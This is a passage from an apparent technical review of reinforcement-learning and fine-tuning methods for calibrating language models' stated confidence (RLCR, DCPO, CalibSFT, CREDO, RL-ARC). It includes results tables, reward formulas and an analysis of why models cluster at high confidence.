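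| Lee and Lee | other questions | 46% → 40% | 0.44 → 0.53 | 0.61 → 0.52 |
| Wang and colleagues | mathematics | 59% → 64% | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.72 → 0.73 |
| Wang and colleagues | other questions | 45% → 44% | 0.47 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.64 |
| Fan and colleagues | mathematics | 44% → 71% | 0.47 → 0.20 | 0.64 → 0.78 |
| Fan and colleagues | code | 46% → 50% | 0.42 → 0.32 | 0.69 → 0.72 |

ECE fell wherever accuracy rose, and vice versa, as it would if stated confidence mostly stayed high. AUROC showed no consistent pattern. Lee and Lee started from a distilled reasoning model, as Skywork's developers did, but their model's AUROC fell. So the starting point can't fully explain why Zeng and colleagues found better discrimination after reinforcement learning.

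### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that rewarding accuracy and calibration together, as RLCR does, creates a conflict between the two goals. If a model is overconfident and its more confident replies are more often right, training that favors those replies raises both accuracy and confidence. Training to reduce overconfidence then works against that increase in confidence.

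Their method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), scores the two parts of a reply separately. The reasoning and answer earn the correctness reward. The stated confidence earns $-|c-t|$, where the target is

$$t=\tfrac12 g+\tfrac12 z$$

and $g$ is the share of the model's eight attempts at the question that were right. If five of the eight were right, the target is about 0.81 for a right attempt and 0.31 for a wrong one. The group average makes the target less noisy than a single right-or-wrong result.

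On the five mathematics sets, DCPO had an average accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, while RLCR had an average accuracy of 56.5% and an ECE of 0.139. The evidence that RLCR lowers accuracy is weaker than this comparison suggests, because the RLVR model got 57.4% right when it also had to state its confidence, less than a point more than RLCR. RLCR was more accurate than that model on three of the five sets and less accurate on the two AIME sets, which have only 30 problems each.

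Other teams' results on mathematics are mixed. Wang and colleagues found RLCR about 1 point more accurate than RLVR, while Fan and colleagues found it about 2 points less accurate. Any loss of accuracy seems to be small and to depend on the training setup.

### Why do models keep stating high confidence?

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence levels that the model states. Wang and colleagues sampled three open models before any calibration training. The models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, and their stated confidence clustered at high values even for wrong answers. The researchers call this starting distribution the confidence prior.

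Suppose a model can state confidence values $c_1,\ldots,c_K$ with probabilities $\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_K$. Let $u_i$ be the expected reward for stating $c_i$, and let $J$ be the average reward over all the values. If $\eta_i$ is the score inside the model that controls how often it states $c_i$, then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i(u_i-J).$$

The update towards a confidence value is proportional to how often the model already states it. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence 98% of the time and 60% confidence the other 2%. Stating 60% earns 0.1225 more reward on average, but the expected update towards it is only about 0.0024. If the model stated the two values equally often, the update would be about 0.031, or 13 times as large.

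Training usually compares a small group of replies to the same question. With this model, only about 15% of groups of eight would include a reply that states 60%. The other groups provide no evidence that 60% would have been better. The model could still learn to use lower values, but training may end first.

Fan and colleagues found the same clustering after training with both RLCR and DCPO. The models' stated confidence was no more varied than if they had used fewer than ten values equally often.

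Besides lowering average confidence, the calibration reward in RLCR evidently taught the model something about which answers were right, even though the model used a limited range of confidence values. Wang and colleagues report that AUROC did not improve during training, but in their final tests on mathematics it was 0.824, up from 0.719 for the untrained model.

### Teaching a wider range of confidence first

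Wang and colleagues propose CalibSFT, a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 replies to each question and replace the confidence stated in each reply with a target halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the reply's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model is right 60% of the time, the target is 0.8 for a right reply and 0.3 for a wrong one, so the average target is still 0.6.

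Most of these confidence targets are 0 or 1, because the model often solves a problem every time or never. The training set therefore includes 349 examples for each of 100 target values. The model is trained to state the target confidence for both right and wrong replies, but it is trained on the reasoning only in right ones, so that it doesn't learn to repeat its mistakes.

The table shows the effect of adding CalibSFT before RLCR:

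| Test questions | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 |
| Mathematics | CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 |
| Other questions | RLCR | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Other questions | CalibSFT, then RLCR | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT also lowered ECE and raised AUROC for the four other confidence-training methods in the study, including DCPO. This supports the idea that the starting distribution limits reinforcement learning. But CalibSFT also gives the model direct information about its success rate on each question, so the wider range of values may not be the only reason it helps. Building the training data required sampling more than 1.8 million replies.

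On the non-mathematical questions, fine-tuning alone made the model less overconfident, lowering ECE from 0.469 to 0.255. It did not make the model better at identifying its mistakes, and AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612.

### Two other approaches from 2026

Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, calculates confidence from token probabilities instead of having the model write a number. It reserves one token for high confidence and one for low confidence. After an answer, it divides the high token's probability by the two tokens' combined probability. The result can vary smoothly, and training can adjust it directly without the model first having to generate a particular number.

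After CREDO training on mathematics, 98.6% of the answers in the half with the highest confidence were correct, compared with 95.2% after RLCR. However, CREDO needs access to the model's token probabilities, so it doesn't help users who see only text.

The same study suggests that a model loses useful information when it writes its confidence as a single number. For a model trained only for correctness, replacing the stated number with an average of the digits it might have written, weighted by their probabilities, raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.775 to 0.864 without further training.

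Lee and Lee keep the written confidence score and add a second one, $r$, for the model's confidence in its reasoning. Their method, RL-ARC, starts from the RLCR reward and subtracts a penalty proportional to $(c-r)^2$ for right answers and to $r^2$ for wrong ones. With Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC had an ECE of 0.17 on non-mathematical questions, compared with 0.22 for RLCR, and slightly higher accuracy.

Some of this gain may come from a general push towards lower confidence. If both penalties have weight $\lambda$, the best reasoning confidence is $r=pc$, and the best answer confidence is then

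$$c=\frac{p}{1+\lambda p(1-p)}.$$

This is below the true probability whenever $p$ is between 0 and 1. With $p=0.6$ and $\lambda=1$, the model should state about 48%. A smaller weight would reduce the bias. The bias can help an overconfident model on unfamiliar questions but would hurt a model already well calibrated.

### What does trained confidence measure?

A model trained to predict its own accuracy may learn two things: how well it does on familiar topics, and how strongly it favors one answer. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tested this with ten small open models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. They trained each model to predict, before answering, the probability it would give to the correct option. After training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy on held-out topics averaged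 0.73. Before training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was 0.04.

The researchers also measured output consistency, or how concentrated the model's probabilities were on one option. If $H$ is the entropy of those probabilities and $M$ is the number of options, consistency is

$$1-\frac{H}{\log M}.$$

Suppose a model gives 97% probability to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others. Its accuracy on that question is 0.01, but its consistency is about 0.88.

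The trained models' confidence followed accuracy more closely on questions close to the training data, and followed consistency (how reliably a model chose the same answer) more closely on distant ones. For example, when Qwen3.5-9B was trained and tested on arithmetic, its confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When it was trained on medical questions and tested on other medical topics, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.94. It was often highly confident when it reliably chose the same wrong answer.

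This could help explain why RLCR had an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA but 0.21 on other question sets. A model may learn how often it is right on familiar questions, but on unfamiliar ones it may only be able to judge how settled its answer is. The link is uncertain because Yax and colleagues read confidence from internal activations instead of asking models to state it, and their models answered without a chain of thought. Long reasoning might expose some consistent mistakes by bringing up evidence against them.
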